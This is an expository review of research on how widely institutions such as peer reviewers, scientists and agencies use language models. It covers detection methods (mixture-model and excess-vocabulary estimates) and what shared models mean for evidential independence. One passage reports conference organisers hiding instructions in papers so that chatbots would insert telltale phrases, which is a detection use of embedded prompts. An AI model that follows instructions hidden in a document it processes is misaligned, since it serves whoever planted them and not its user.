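# Measuring How Far Supposedly Independent Institutions Rely on the Same Language Models

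## What it means for institutions to share a language model

Reviewers, press offices, newspapers, government agencies and members of the public count as separate sources, so when several of them report the same thing, readers usually take their agreement as a reason to believe it. Many of these sources now write with a language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that writes, edits or summarises on request. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) found signs of LLM use in peer reviews, scientific papers, consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the number of major models at roughly three to five. Two sources with different names and staff may therefore rely on a shared model, meaning the same model or closely related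 models from one family. Researchers want to know how often this happens and how strongly the agreement of such sources still supports a claim.

Suppose an editor sends a paper to three scientists, and all three reply that the error bars in Figure 2 are missing. Their letters can look the same whether each scientist noticed the problem alone or they all asked the same chatbot for the paper's weaknesses. In the first case the editor has three findings, but in the second the editor may have only one, repeated three times.

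Reviewers of the same paper have become more likely to raise the same problems at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, split reviews into individual problems and counted how many problems two reviews of the same paper share, as a fraction of the shorter list. The average rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for the 2027 one. A third review still added many new problems, with 6.12 that the other two had missed in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027. The rise does not by itself show that chatbots caused it, because overlap also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, between reviews not flagged by a detector (a classifier that scores a text for signs of LLM writing).

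### Where a model's habits come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called "weights", when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they reward the outputs they want, often based on human ratings. Everyone who uses that version of the model uses the same weights. Its answers to the same request vary because the software picks words partly by chance, but the probability of each answer is the same whoever sends the request.

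Some of the habits involve wording. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, one from before post-training and one from after, continue the same scientific abstracts. The earlier version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the later version used it 51.4 times. They then showed people pairs of abstracts of about equal length, and people chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward argue that training on many such ratings can turn this very slight preference into a fixed one.

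Judgements also repeat, though researchers dispute how much. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. They still doubt the larger claim, because much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes simply from answering the same request. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison either, and people may well compare time to a river too.

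Forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against outcomes. Spiro put 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation is high partly because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "about 50 percent" to everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even without any common source. The three models do tend to be wrong together, but the 0.77 figure overstates how much they have in common.

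### How a model enters a document

An author can use a model lightly, to translate a finished text or to polish its grammar and tone. The model can also draft paragraphs from the author's notes, or write the whole document from a short request. Authors can also ask the model for the judgement itself, such as whether a paper is sound or a rule is a good idea, and then perhaps write every word themselves.

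Everyday use seems to lean towards reworking existing text. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two-thirds of writing requests ask for changes to text that the user supplied. Deming, who co-wrote the underlying study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" involves tasks like summarising documents, critiquing opinion pieces, cutting text to length and translating. Critiquing an opinion piece requires judgement, however, so the category includes both light and deep use.

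The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to separate the two. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that one of the conference's two policies let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or write it. In a survey afterwards, reviewers most often reported polishing (73.8 percent), understanding the paper (66.5 percent) and reviewing related work (37.5 percent). Of the reviewers under this policy, 36.5 percent admitted to at least one prohibited use. Some permitted uses can also reduce independence. If two reviewers first encounter a paper through the same model's summary, both may notice what the summary emphasised, and the wording of their reviews would not reveal its influence.

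### What a second report adds

Two sources are evidentially independent when, once you know the truth, learning one source's report doesn't help you predict the other's. Suppose, for example, that a paper has an even chance of containing a certain flaw, and that a reviewer reports the flaw 80 percent of the time if it is there and 20 percent of the time if it is not. A report of the flaw is four times as likely if the flaw is there, so it raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A second report from an independent, equally accurate reviewer multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent.

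If the second reviewer copies the first, the second letter will match the first whether or not the flaw exists, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. With three reviewers, the odds are 64 to 1 if all three work independently, but still 4 to 1 if two of them copy the first. If the second of two reviewers copies half the time and reads the paper properly the other half, two matching reports give odds of 6 to 1, or about an 86 percent chance that the flaw exists.

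The words "given the truth" matter because independent reviewers often agree. In the example, once the first reviewer has reported the flaw, the chance that the second will report it rises from 50 to 68 percent. This increase is not a sign of copying, since it occurs only because the first report makes it more likely that the flaw exists.

Quality can also make up for lost independence. A single source that finds the flaw just as often but raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time gives odds of 16 to 1 on its own, the same as the two independent reviewers together. Whether a shared model leaves a reader worse off on balance depends on how good it is as well as how many people use it.

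### Four quantities

Research on shared models deals with four quantities. Prevalence is the share of a body of text that is LLM-assisted, meaning that a model wrote or substantially edited it. Common-model use is the extent to which the assisted texts come from the same model. Convergence is a rise in the similarity of texts from different sources, in wording or in content. Lost evidence is the drop in how much a reader can learn from agreement among those texts. An argument from prevalence to lost evidence needs separate support for each step.

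Widespread use of AI does not show that institutions use the same model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses detector labels that mark 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21 percent, as AI-generated. If those reviews were distributed at random, both reviews would be labeled AI-generated in about 4.4 percent of pairs. If the labeled reviews were also split evenly among five models, both would come from the same model in fewer than 1 percent of pairs. The real split is unknown because, as Gusev points out, one cannot tell from a detector's flag which model wrote a review. Different brand names do not guarantee different sources either. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sensibly recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, but the tendency of Spiro's three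 models to miss together limits how much variety this adds.

Using the same model also doesn't show that institutions' judgments have converged. Gusev took 600 sets of ICLR reviews from before 2023 and had GPT-6 Luna polish two human reviews in each set while keeping their points. The overlap in the problems they raised rose by only 0.5 percentage points, and by 0.9 when the model rewrote each review from an outline of its points, so the reviewers' criticisms stayed about as different as before. In real ICLR reviews from 2026 and 2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 points more when both were flagged for language model use than when neither was. Polishing therefore probably explains only a small part of that difference.

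The hardest step to judge is whether convergence means that evidence has been lost, because sources can also agree because they are right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They counted two criticisms as similar only if both the target and the complaint matched, so missing error bars and a poor colour scheme in the same figure counted as different criticisms. By this measure, the overlap was 21 percent between pairs of AI reviewers and 3 percent between pairs of human reviewers. Yet the scientists judged between 82 and 86 percent of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, so much of the agreement could come from real flaws in the papers. To tell how much evidence is lost through the overlap, one would need to know how often the models make the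 same *wrong* criticism.

Agreement is also harder to interpret when some cases are easier than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that agreement can be called "too much" only relative to a chosen assumption about how often independent sources would agree. Two unconnected sources that are each right 70 percent of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 58 percent of cases by chance. But if each is right on 90 percent of the easy half and 50 percent of the hard half, the figure is 66 percent, and the extra eight points come from the variation in difficulty. When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in two large sets of test results, most of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared. They also warn that this adjustment can overcorrect, because if all the models under study are alike, their shared blind spots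 can be counted as hard questions.

Even if sharing a language model makes institutions less independent, that does not settle whether sharing is bad. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that using one algorithm for every decision in a field is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They write about hiring, lending and criminal justice, where the worry is that the same people will be refused everywhere. An editor who counts matching reviews has the narrower problem of deciding how much their agreement should raise the odds that they are right.

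### Why a baseline has to predate late 2022

Institutions were never fully independent. Long before chatbots existed, newspapers reprinted press releases and campaigns sent form letters to agencies. Similarity or shared error today is therefore weak evidence of reliance on the same language models unless it is compared with the same measure from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

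Spiro's results show how a study could mislead without a baseline from before ChatGPT's release. He found that human forecasters and the models tended to err on the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87, for questions from before the release. The match vanished for questions that closed afterwards. Had it appeared only in those later questions, it would have looked like people absorbing the models' biases. Neither correlation is firm, because there were only five subject categories, but chatbots that the public did not yet have cannot have caused the earlier one. Spiro suggests that the models picked up human biases from their training text.

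Researchers also tested the instruments on early data. Liang estimated the amount of model-written text in conference reviews from before ChatGPT and got values close to zero, as expected. Gusev checked whether his detector simply gives high scores to reviewers who raise common complaints, and found that overlap among the highest-scoring ICLR reviews of 2020 to 2022 was no higher than among the rest.

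A comparison group of present-day human writers would be simpler to use than old text, but it is hard to find one. Kim, Deng and colleagues ran a sample of ICML 2026 reviews through a detector. Where reviewers were not allowed to use an LLM, it classed only 52.2 percent of the reviews as human-written. Detectors often flag human text that a model has only polished, so the true share of independent judgement may be higher. Old text has a drawback too, because institutions change their procedures. Gusev's ICLR data contain final reviews up to 2025 and reviews from the discussion phase after that, so his main comparison covers only 2026 and 2027.

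### Why the influence stays hidden

Readers mostly depend on authors to disclose that they used a model, and authors have reasons not to, such as a ban on using one. In an anonymous survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, 22.5 percent of ICML reviewers whom the rules forbade to use an LLM at all said they had used one. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers to make chatbots insert telltale phrases into their output, which detected around 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban. This method could only detect reviewers who uploaded the paper to a chatbot and left the phrases in.

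The pattern looks similar outside peer review. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a workplace study with 48,340 respondents in which over half reported concealing their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. They also describe a "ghostwriter" effect, in which people may not feel that they authored text a model produced, yet still not credit the model. A general disclosure such as "with AI assistance" can cover anything from corrected punctuation to an opinion taken from the model. It also doesn't name the model, which is what a reader comparing two sources would most need to know.

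## Estimating the share of model-written text from reference samples

Authors often don't disclose that they used a language model, so researchers estimate the share of model-written text from the texts themselves. One widely used method needs two reference samples, one written by people and one by a model. It finds the mix of the two that best matches the words in the texts being studied. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* to study peer reviews at AI conferences, and Liang later applied it to press releases and consumer complaints.

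### From word counts to a percentage

The first step is to collect text that no chatbot can have written. Liang and colleagues took about 40,000 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, all written before ChatGPT was released. They then gave GPT-4 the text of papers and reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. The two samples have to match in subject and purpose. Otherwise, a word could look typical of models only because the model's sample covered different topics.

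Next, they counted how many sentences contained each adjective. For an adjective t, p(t) is the share of human-written sentences that contain it, and q(t) is the share of model-written sentences that do. They chose adjectives because these gave steadier results than adverbs, verbs or nouns, and they left out technical terms.

These rates give two probabilities for any sentence x. P(x) is the probability that a human sentence contains exactly the adjectives in x. It is the product of p(t) for every adjective in the sentence and 1 − p(t) for every adjective on the list that the sentence lacks. Q(x) is the same calculation with q(t). Multiplying assumes that adjectives occur independently, which is only roughly true.

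Now suppose that a model wrote a share α (alpha) of the sentences in the corpus. The probability of drawing sentence x is then (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x), a formula that statisticians call a mixture model. The last step is to find the α that makes the whole corpus most probable, by maximising

L(α) = Σ log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x))

where Σ means adding up over all sentences x in the corpus. The logarithm turns a product of many tiny probabilities into a sum, without changing which α gives the highest value.

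A single word is enough to show how this works. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 11 percent of model sentences and 3 percent of the sentences in a corpus. An all-human corpus would have a rate of 1 percent, and each tenth of model text adds one percentage point. A rate of 3 percent therefore requires two tenths:

α = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.11 − 0.01) = 0.2

Maximising L(α) gives the same answer. For 10,000 sentences, 300 of which contain the word, L is about −1,370 at α = 0.1, −1,347 at α = 0.2 and −1,362 at α = 0.3. With hundreds of words, no single α fits every word perfectly, and the words that best separate the two samples have the most influence on the maximum.

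### Why a corpus is easier to judge than a document

In this example, the model wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences. The word appears in 220 of those and in 80 of the 8,000 human ones. Flagging every sentence with the word would miss 1,780 model sentences and wrongly flag 80 human ones. The total of 300 still gives the right share because the calculation uses the word's overall rate, not the authorship of each sentence.

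Chance errors shrink as the corpus grows. With 10,000 sentences, the standard error of α (the typical size of the chance error) is 1.7 percentage points. With 26 sentences, the length of an average conference review, it is 33 points, which makes the estimate useless. Real applications have smaller errors because they use many words, but their errors also shrink as the corpus grows. Liang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the likely error that falls with the square root of the number of sentences, so four times as much text halves the limit.

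However, their proof assumes that P and Q are known exactly. If a reference sample misrepresents how people write or how the model writes, a larger corpus will not correct the error.

### The first estimates, for AI conference reviews

Liang and colleagues first tested the method on known mixtures of human reviews from ICLR 2023, also from before ChatGPT, and model-written ones, with the model-written share ranging from 0 to 25 percent. The estimate was 1.6 percent when the true share was 0, 10.5 percent when it was 10, and 23.3 percent when it was 25. The method slightly overstated small shares and understated large ones. On 2022 reviews from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, and CoRL, a robot-learning conference, the error was at most 2.4 percentage points. It reached 3.9 points when the model-written test reviews were generated with a different prompt. RADAR, an off-the-shelf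 detector, labelled about 99 percent of the sentences as AI-generated at every true share.

They then estimated the share in reviews from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. The estimates were 6.5 percent at CoRL 2023, 9.1 percent at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6 percent at ICLR 2024 and 16.9 percent at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. For the first three conferences, the estimates for the previous year's reviews were between 1.6 and 2.4 percent. The estimate for reviews at *Nature* and its sister journals did not increase significantly, from 1.0 percent before the release to 1.6 percent after.

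The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, for example 11.3 percent against 8.8 percent at ICLR. It was also higher among reviewers who rated their own confidence at 2 or below on a five-point scale at ICLR (13.2 percent against 10.7) and NeurIPS (10.3 against 8.9), but the difference at the other two conferences was within the margin of error. The largest gap was between ICLR reviewers who never replied in the discussion (13.3 percent) and those who replied at least four times (3.6 percent). A reviewer with too little time may submit late, skip the discussion and turn to a chatbot, so these differences don't show that ChatGPT made reviewers less engaged.

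Liang and colleagues estimated that model-written text was more common in ICLR reviews that resembled other reviews of the same paper. For each paper, they used a numerical representation of each review to find the one most similar to the others and the one least similar. The estimated share of model-written text was 13.1 percent in the most similar reviews and 7.2 percent in the least similar. These representations capture style as well as content, so the reviews could be alike in phrasing while raising different points.

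### What the estimate counts

A model can proofread an entire corpus and barely change α. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT proofread human reviews from ICLR 2023, the estimate rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. They also had a model reduce human reviews to outlines and then expand the outlines into full reviews. The method counted nearly all of this text as model-written, estimating 10.6 percent for a mixture that contained 10 percent of it.

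A high α could therefore come from reviewers who reached their own judgements and had ChatGPT write them up, as Liang and colleagues stress. The method largely misses reviewers who take their judgements from a chatbot but write every word themselves, even though these reviewers matter more for evidential independence.

### How far the answer depends on the reference samples

Liang and colleagues repeated their analysis with other classes of words, and with reference reviews from GPT-3.5, an older model, in place of GPT-4. The estimated shares, in percent, were:

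| Words counted and source of the model text | CoRL 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | ICLR 2024 | EMNLP 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, GPT-4 (main estimate) | 6.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Adverbs, GPT-4 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| Verbs, GPT-4 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 20.6 |
| Nouns, GPT-4 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Adjectives, GPT-3.5 | 8.5 | 13.7 | 16.3 | 24.0 |

The estimates for ICLR range from 9.1 to 16.3 percent across the rows, yet the margin of error is at most 0.3 percentage points in any row. That margin covers only chance variation in the sample of sentences, so it greatly understates the real uncertainty. In every row, EMNLP has the highest share and ICLR has a higher share than NeurIPS. CoRL has the lowest share in three rows but a higher share than NeurIPS in the other two.

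The tests on known mixtures explain part of the gap between the estimates from the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 references. When Liang and colleagues used the GPT-3.5 reference on mixtures containing GPT-4 text, it gave 14.7 percent for a true share of 10 percent and 17.2 percent for a true share of 12.5 percent. If the ICLR reviewers used GPT-4, the estimate of 16.3 percent therefore corresponds to a true share of just under 12 percent, close to the main estimate; if they used GPT-3.5, the true share is about 15 percent. Nobody knows which model they used, and α does not identify it, because a reference sample from one model also picks up text from another.

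### Two answers for computer science abstracts

Two studies' estimates of the share of model-written text differ much more widely for the abstracts of computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv around the start of 2024. *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimated 17.5 percent with the mixture model, while *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) estimated about 35 percent.

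Geng and Trotta asked GPT-3.5 to "revise the following sentences" and gave it abstracts from before ChatGPT. This told them how much each word's frequency would change if ChatGPT revised every abstract. They call that expected change x, and the change that actually occurred after ChatGPT's release h. Their estimate of the share is the value η (eta) that best fits all the chosen words by least squares:

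η = Σhx / Σx²

With a single word, this reduces to h/x, the observed change divided by the change expected if a language model had processed all the text. The mixture model's one-word calculation has the same form, so both estimates depend on how strongly the language model altered the reference text.

Geng and Trotta had a model revise text, which leaves many of the original words in place. Liang and colleagues had a model reduce text to an outline and then write it out again, which leaves fewer. Suppose that revision raises the share of sentences containing a certain word from 1 to 6 percent, while a complete rewrite raises it to 11 percent. If the share in a corpus is 3 percent, the corpus could be 40 percent revised text or 20 percent rewritten text. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap between the estimates of 35 and 17.5 percent, though the teams also chose their words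 differently.

Neither figure is the share of authors who used ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta call theirs a relative value and point out that it could exceed 100 percent if real authors used prompts that changed the text more than Geng and Trotta's prompt did. The 17.5 percent is the mixture model's estimate of the share of sentences written by a language model, although Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported it as the share of computer science papers with at least some content drafted by AI. That estimate could mean that a language model wrote 17.5 percent of the abstracts in full, or half of the sentences in 35 percent of them.

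The two approaches do agree on which fields use models more. Geng and Trotta found between 10 and 20 percent in astrophysics and condensed-matter physics and a much smaller rise in mathematics. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) extended the mixture estimates to September 2024 and found up to 22 percent in computer science, compared with up to 9 percent in mathematics.

### A reading of 18 percent before ChatGPT existed

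Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, studied about 12,000 abstracts a year from a Japanese government grant scheme. They mainly used a classifier that labels whole abstracts as human-written or AI-generated, but also tried the mixture model as a check. They used abstracts from 2018 to 2021 as the human reference. To make the model reference, they had two open models write new abstracts from bullet-point summaries of the old ones.

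On held-out abstracts, the estimate averaged 0.149 for known human text and 0.888 for known model text. It averaged 0.183 for the real abstracts of 2022. Researchers wrote those by about April of that year, more than half a year before ChatGPT's release, so the true share should be close to zero. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura therefore warn against reading the estimates as rates of AI use.

Part of the bias probably arises because they estimated α for each abstract separately and averaged the results. The method cannot give an α below zero, so chance errors in purely human text can only push the estimate up. For example, if human documents have 26 sentences each, about 77 percent of them will not contain the word that appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of model ones, and their estimates will be 0. Another 20 percent will contain it in one sentence and get an estimate of 28 percent,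 and a few will get higher estimates. The average is almost 8 percent, although no model wrote any of the text. Pooling all the sentences before estimating α avoids most of this error, because documents with fewer uses than expected then offset those with more.

Since the bias is known from the test abstracts, one can try to remove it. If each abstract is either entirely human or entirely model-written, the average should rise in a straight line from 0.149 to 0.888 as the true share goes from 0 to 100 percent. The 2026 average of 0.390 then corresponds to this share:

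(0.390 − 0.149) / (0.888 − 0.149) = 0.33

Using the 2022 value of 0.183 as the zero point gives 29 percent, while the classifier's estimate was 19.2 percent. The 2026 level is therefore uncertain, somewhere between about a fifth and a third, and abstracts that mix human and model sentences would complicate the correction further.

The two methods agree much better about change over time:

| Year | Average α from the mixture model | Share that the classifier labelled AI-generated |
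|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.183 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 0.187 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 0.192 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 0.241 | 5.6% |
| 2026 | 0.390 | 19.2% |

Both series are nearly flat until 2024 and then climb. Each rises three times as much from 2025 to 2026 as from 2024 to 2025.

### Which comparisons survive the bias

The estimates in these studies can be wrong in two ways. They can be above zero when no text is model-written, as when human text gives 0.149. They can also be wrong in scale, as when a gentle revision prompt doubles the result. The estimate is roughly a + bα, where α is the true share of model-written text, a is the error when that share is zero, and b is the scale factor.

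If a and b are the same for two groups, the order of their estimates is correct. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes a but not b, so the size of the difference is still uncertain. Comparing two differences removes both errors, which may be why the two Japanese series agree on the factor of three. Claims that use has doubled or tripled are the least reliable, because a nonzero a distorts them badly. For Japan, the mixture averages roughly doubled between 2022 and 2026, while the classifier's share grew more than 25-fold.

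Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, applied the mixture model to biomedical papers, using word rates that earlier researchers had calculated from biology preprints. The average estimated share was about 0.05 in both 2021 and 2022 and 0.19 in 2025. They handle the zero error sensibly by treating 0.05 as the level to expect without any AI use. Their evidence is therefore stronger for an increase of about 14 percentage points than for a level of 19 percent.

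Comparisons between different kinds of text are much weaker, because a and b may differ. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used word rates from computer science abstracts to judge both full papers and reviews at ICLR 2025. It counted documents with α above 15 percent as LLM-assisted, which gave 3.3 percent of papers and 26.7 percent of reviews. Reviewers may well use models more than authors do, but a short human review can also cross the threshold by chance more easily than a long paper can, and a paper with 10 percent model-written text does not count at all. The same caution applies to comparisons between newspapers and government agencies, or between texts in different languages. Liang and colleagues' comparison of early and late reviews at one conference is safer, because they measured the same kind of text against the same references.

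Estimated trends are fairly reliable over a few years but less so over longer periods. Writers switch to newer models, and a reference sample from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 may miss the words that newer models favour. People may also pick up a chatbot's style from what they read, as Geng and Trotta point out, and the sentences they then write themselves raise α. A sharp rise soon after ChatGPT's release is hard to explain without widespread use of models. A plateau in 2026 could mean either that use had levelled off or that the reference sample was out of date. Researchers can generate a fresh model sample whenever a new model appears, but they cannot easily update the human sample, because they can no longer be sure that recent text is free of model writing.

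## Estimating the share from words that became more common

Another approach needs only real documents, whereas the mixture model also needs a sample of model-written text. Researchers measure how often a word appeared before ChatGPT, extend the trend forward, and treat any use above the trend as a trace of language models. They call this surplus "excess vocabulary" and the words that show it "marker words".

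### The first counts

Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, applied a simple version of this method to Dimensions, a database of scholarly articles. Gray took 24 adjectives and adverbs that Liang and colleagues had found to be unusually frequent in conference reviews after ChatGPT's release, and added 12 neutral words, such as "after" and "blue", for comparison. For most of the neutral words, the share of articles containing them changed by no more than 5 percent in a year, including in 2023. That year, the share rose by 117 percent for "intricate" and 137 percent for "meticulously".

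Gray then counted the articles that contained at least one of the ten words with the clearest rise. There were 634,831 in 2022 and 752,334 in 2023. If the number had grown by 5 percent, about the most in any earlier year, it would have reached roughly 666,600. The surplus of about 85,800 was 1.6 percent of all articles in 2023. Counting only articles with at least two of the words gave a surplus of about 60,500.

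In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had suddenly become more frequent. They found 379 that suit any research topic, such as "these", "potential" and "delves". According to Lee (2026), who later adapted the method to Korean in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, their main result was that a language model had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024.

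### From a gap to a lower bound

Let q be the share of documents that contain a word at least once, and p the share that would contain it if language models did not exist. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, estimate p by fitting a straight line to monthly values of q from 2018 to 2022 and extending it to the end of 2025. For the word "these" in biomedical abstracts, the line gives a p of 0.33 in December 2025, but q was 0.50. If only language models could have pushed the word above its trend, at least 17 percent of that month's abstracts must be LLM-assisted, since each abstract counts once however often it uses the word.

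Holzwarth and colleagues show that the minimum is actually higher. Let β (beta) be the share of abstracts that are LLM-assisted, and r the share of those assisted abstracts that contain the word. The mixture model's calculation for a single word then becomes

β = (q − p) / (r − p)

Nobody can observe r without a sample of model text. But r is a share, so it cannot be more than 1, and the denominator cannot be more than 1 − p. Therefore

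β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For "these", the share is at least 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25 percent. If 33 of 100 abstracts would contain "these" anyway, a model that puts the word into every abstract it changes has to change about 25, not 17, to bring the total to 50, because about 8 of those 25 would have contained the word without it.

### Why pooling words tightens the bound

A single word gives a weak bound because much of the text that models write doesn't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore pool marker words and count a document if it contains at least one of them. Adding words to the set makes an assisted document more likely to be counted, which brings r closer to 1.

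Suppose that 60 percent of documents are LLM-assisted, and that each marker word appears in 10 percent of unassisted documents and 30 percent of assisted ones, independently of the others. The results are then:

| Marker words in the set | Expected share without models (p) | Observed share (q) | Gap (q − p) | Lower bound on β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 12 points | 13% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% | 25 points | 43% |
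| 10 | 65% | 84% | 19 points | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 95% | 7 points | 60% |

With 20 words, the bound nearly equals the true value. The simple gap never exceeds about 25 points, and it shrinks again once most human documents also contain a marker word. This is why earlier studies that reported the gap put LLM use in 2024 at only 12 to 16 percent, while Holzwarth and colleagues get 31 percent for abstracts and 52 percent for full papers.

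Adding too many words makes the result very sensitive to errors in the forecast of p. With 40 words in the example, p is 98.5 percent, and a forecast one point too low would raise the result from 60 to 76 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore try 19 frequency limits, each time pooling only the marker words rarer than the limit. They discard any set whose result has a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, then take the highest remaining result. For abstracts in December 2025, the best set gave 68 percent, while a set of the 200 rarest words gave only 11 percent. The highest result usually comes from a set that almost every document matches, which means that r is close to 1, so they treat this result as an estimate of β rather than just a minimum.

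They tested the estimate on simulated data with 100,000 documents a year and 500 marker words, each 1.5 to 6 times as frequent in assisted text. It was within 2 percentage points of the true share at every level from 0 to 100 percent. This is good evidence for the pooling step, but it doesn't test the trend line, because the human word frequencies were taken directly from the simulated documents of the earlier year rather than forecast.

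### Nine in ten biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Some sections are much longer than others and so offer more chances for a marker word to appear. They therefore repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. The estimated shares with signs of LLM use were:

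| Text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Whole Discussion section | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Whole Methods section | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| 255 words from the Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| 255 words from the Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| 255 words from anywhere in the paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

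The 89 percent (standard error 3 points) is the share of papers in which a model left traces anywhere in the text. For a passage from a random place in the paper, the figure is 40 percent. Both figures count passages that a model edited as well as those it wrote, so neither is the share of text written by a model.

Discussion passages show signs of LLM use about twice as often as Methods passages. Authors interpret their results in the Discussion, so a model's judgement could replace their own most there. They also write the most free-form prose in that section and may most want help with their English there. Word counts cannot show whether authors used a model to interpret their results or to improve their writing.

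Holzwarth and colleagues see some support for their estimates in surveys. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70 percent of respondents used language models for writing assistance. An earlier survey matches the estimates less closely. In spring 2024, 28 percent of 5,229 researchers had used a model to edit a paper, while the estimate for full papers that year is 52 percent. However, the share of papers can be higher than the share of researchers, because most papers have several authors and only one of them needs to run the text through a chatbot.

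### Countries that now use the same words

The estimates vary widely by the first author's country. For 2025 as a whole, they are highest for South Korea (85 percent), China (82 percent) and Taiwan (80 percent). The estimate for the United States is 39 percent, and the United Kingdom has the lowest, at 28 percent. The combined estimate is 37 percent for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72 percent for all others.

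At the same time, the two groups' vocabulary has become more alike. In 2022, 92 percent of papers from the English-speaking countries contained at least one of 251 marker words, compared with 79 percent of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96 and 95 percent. The gap had to narrow as both shares approached 100 percent, but that does not fully explain the change, because the relative difference in papers with no marker word also shrank. Such papers were more than twice as common outside the English-speaking countries in 2022 (21 against 8 percent), but almost equally common in both groups by 2025 (5 against 4 percent).

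This convergence is only in wording. Laboratories in Seoul and London can both write that "these" findings have "potential" while reporting opposite results.

The country figures also suggest that the lower bound can be too high. With the same 251 words, the estimate for all papers in 2025 is 68 percent, but the average of the two groups' estimates, weighted by number of papers, is about 61 percent. The formula assumes that authors who use a model would otherwise have used marker words as often as everyone else. But authors outside the English-speaking countries used these words less before 2023 and appear to use models more now. Each assisted paper therefore adds more to the gap than the formula allows for, so the combined estimate is too high. This probably explains most of the seven-point difference, and the 89 percent may be somewhat too high for the same reason. The simple gap, q − p,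 does not have this problem.

### A test on years before ChatGPT

The estimate depends on p, which nobody can observe after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that a straight-line projection becomes less reliable each year. One way to measure its error is to use earlier years to forecast a year before ChatGPT, when any excess over the forecast must be error.

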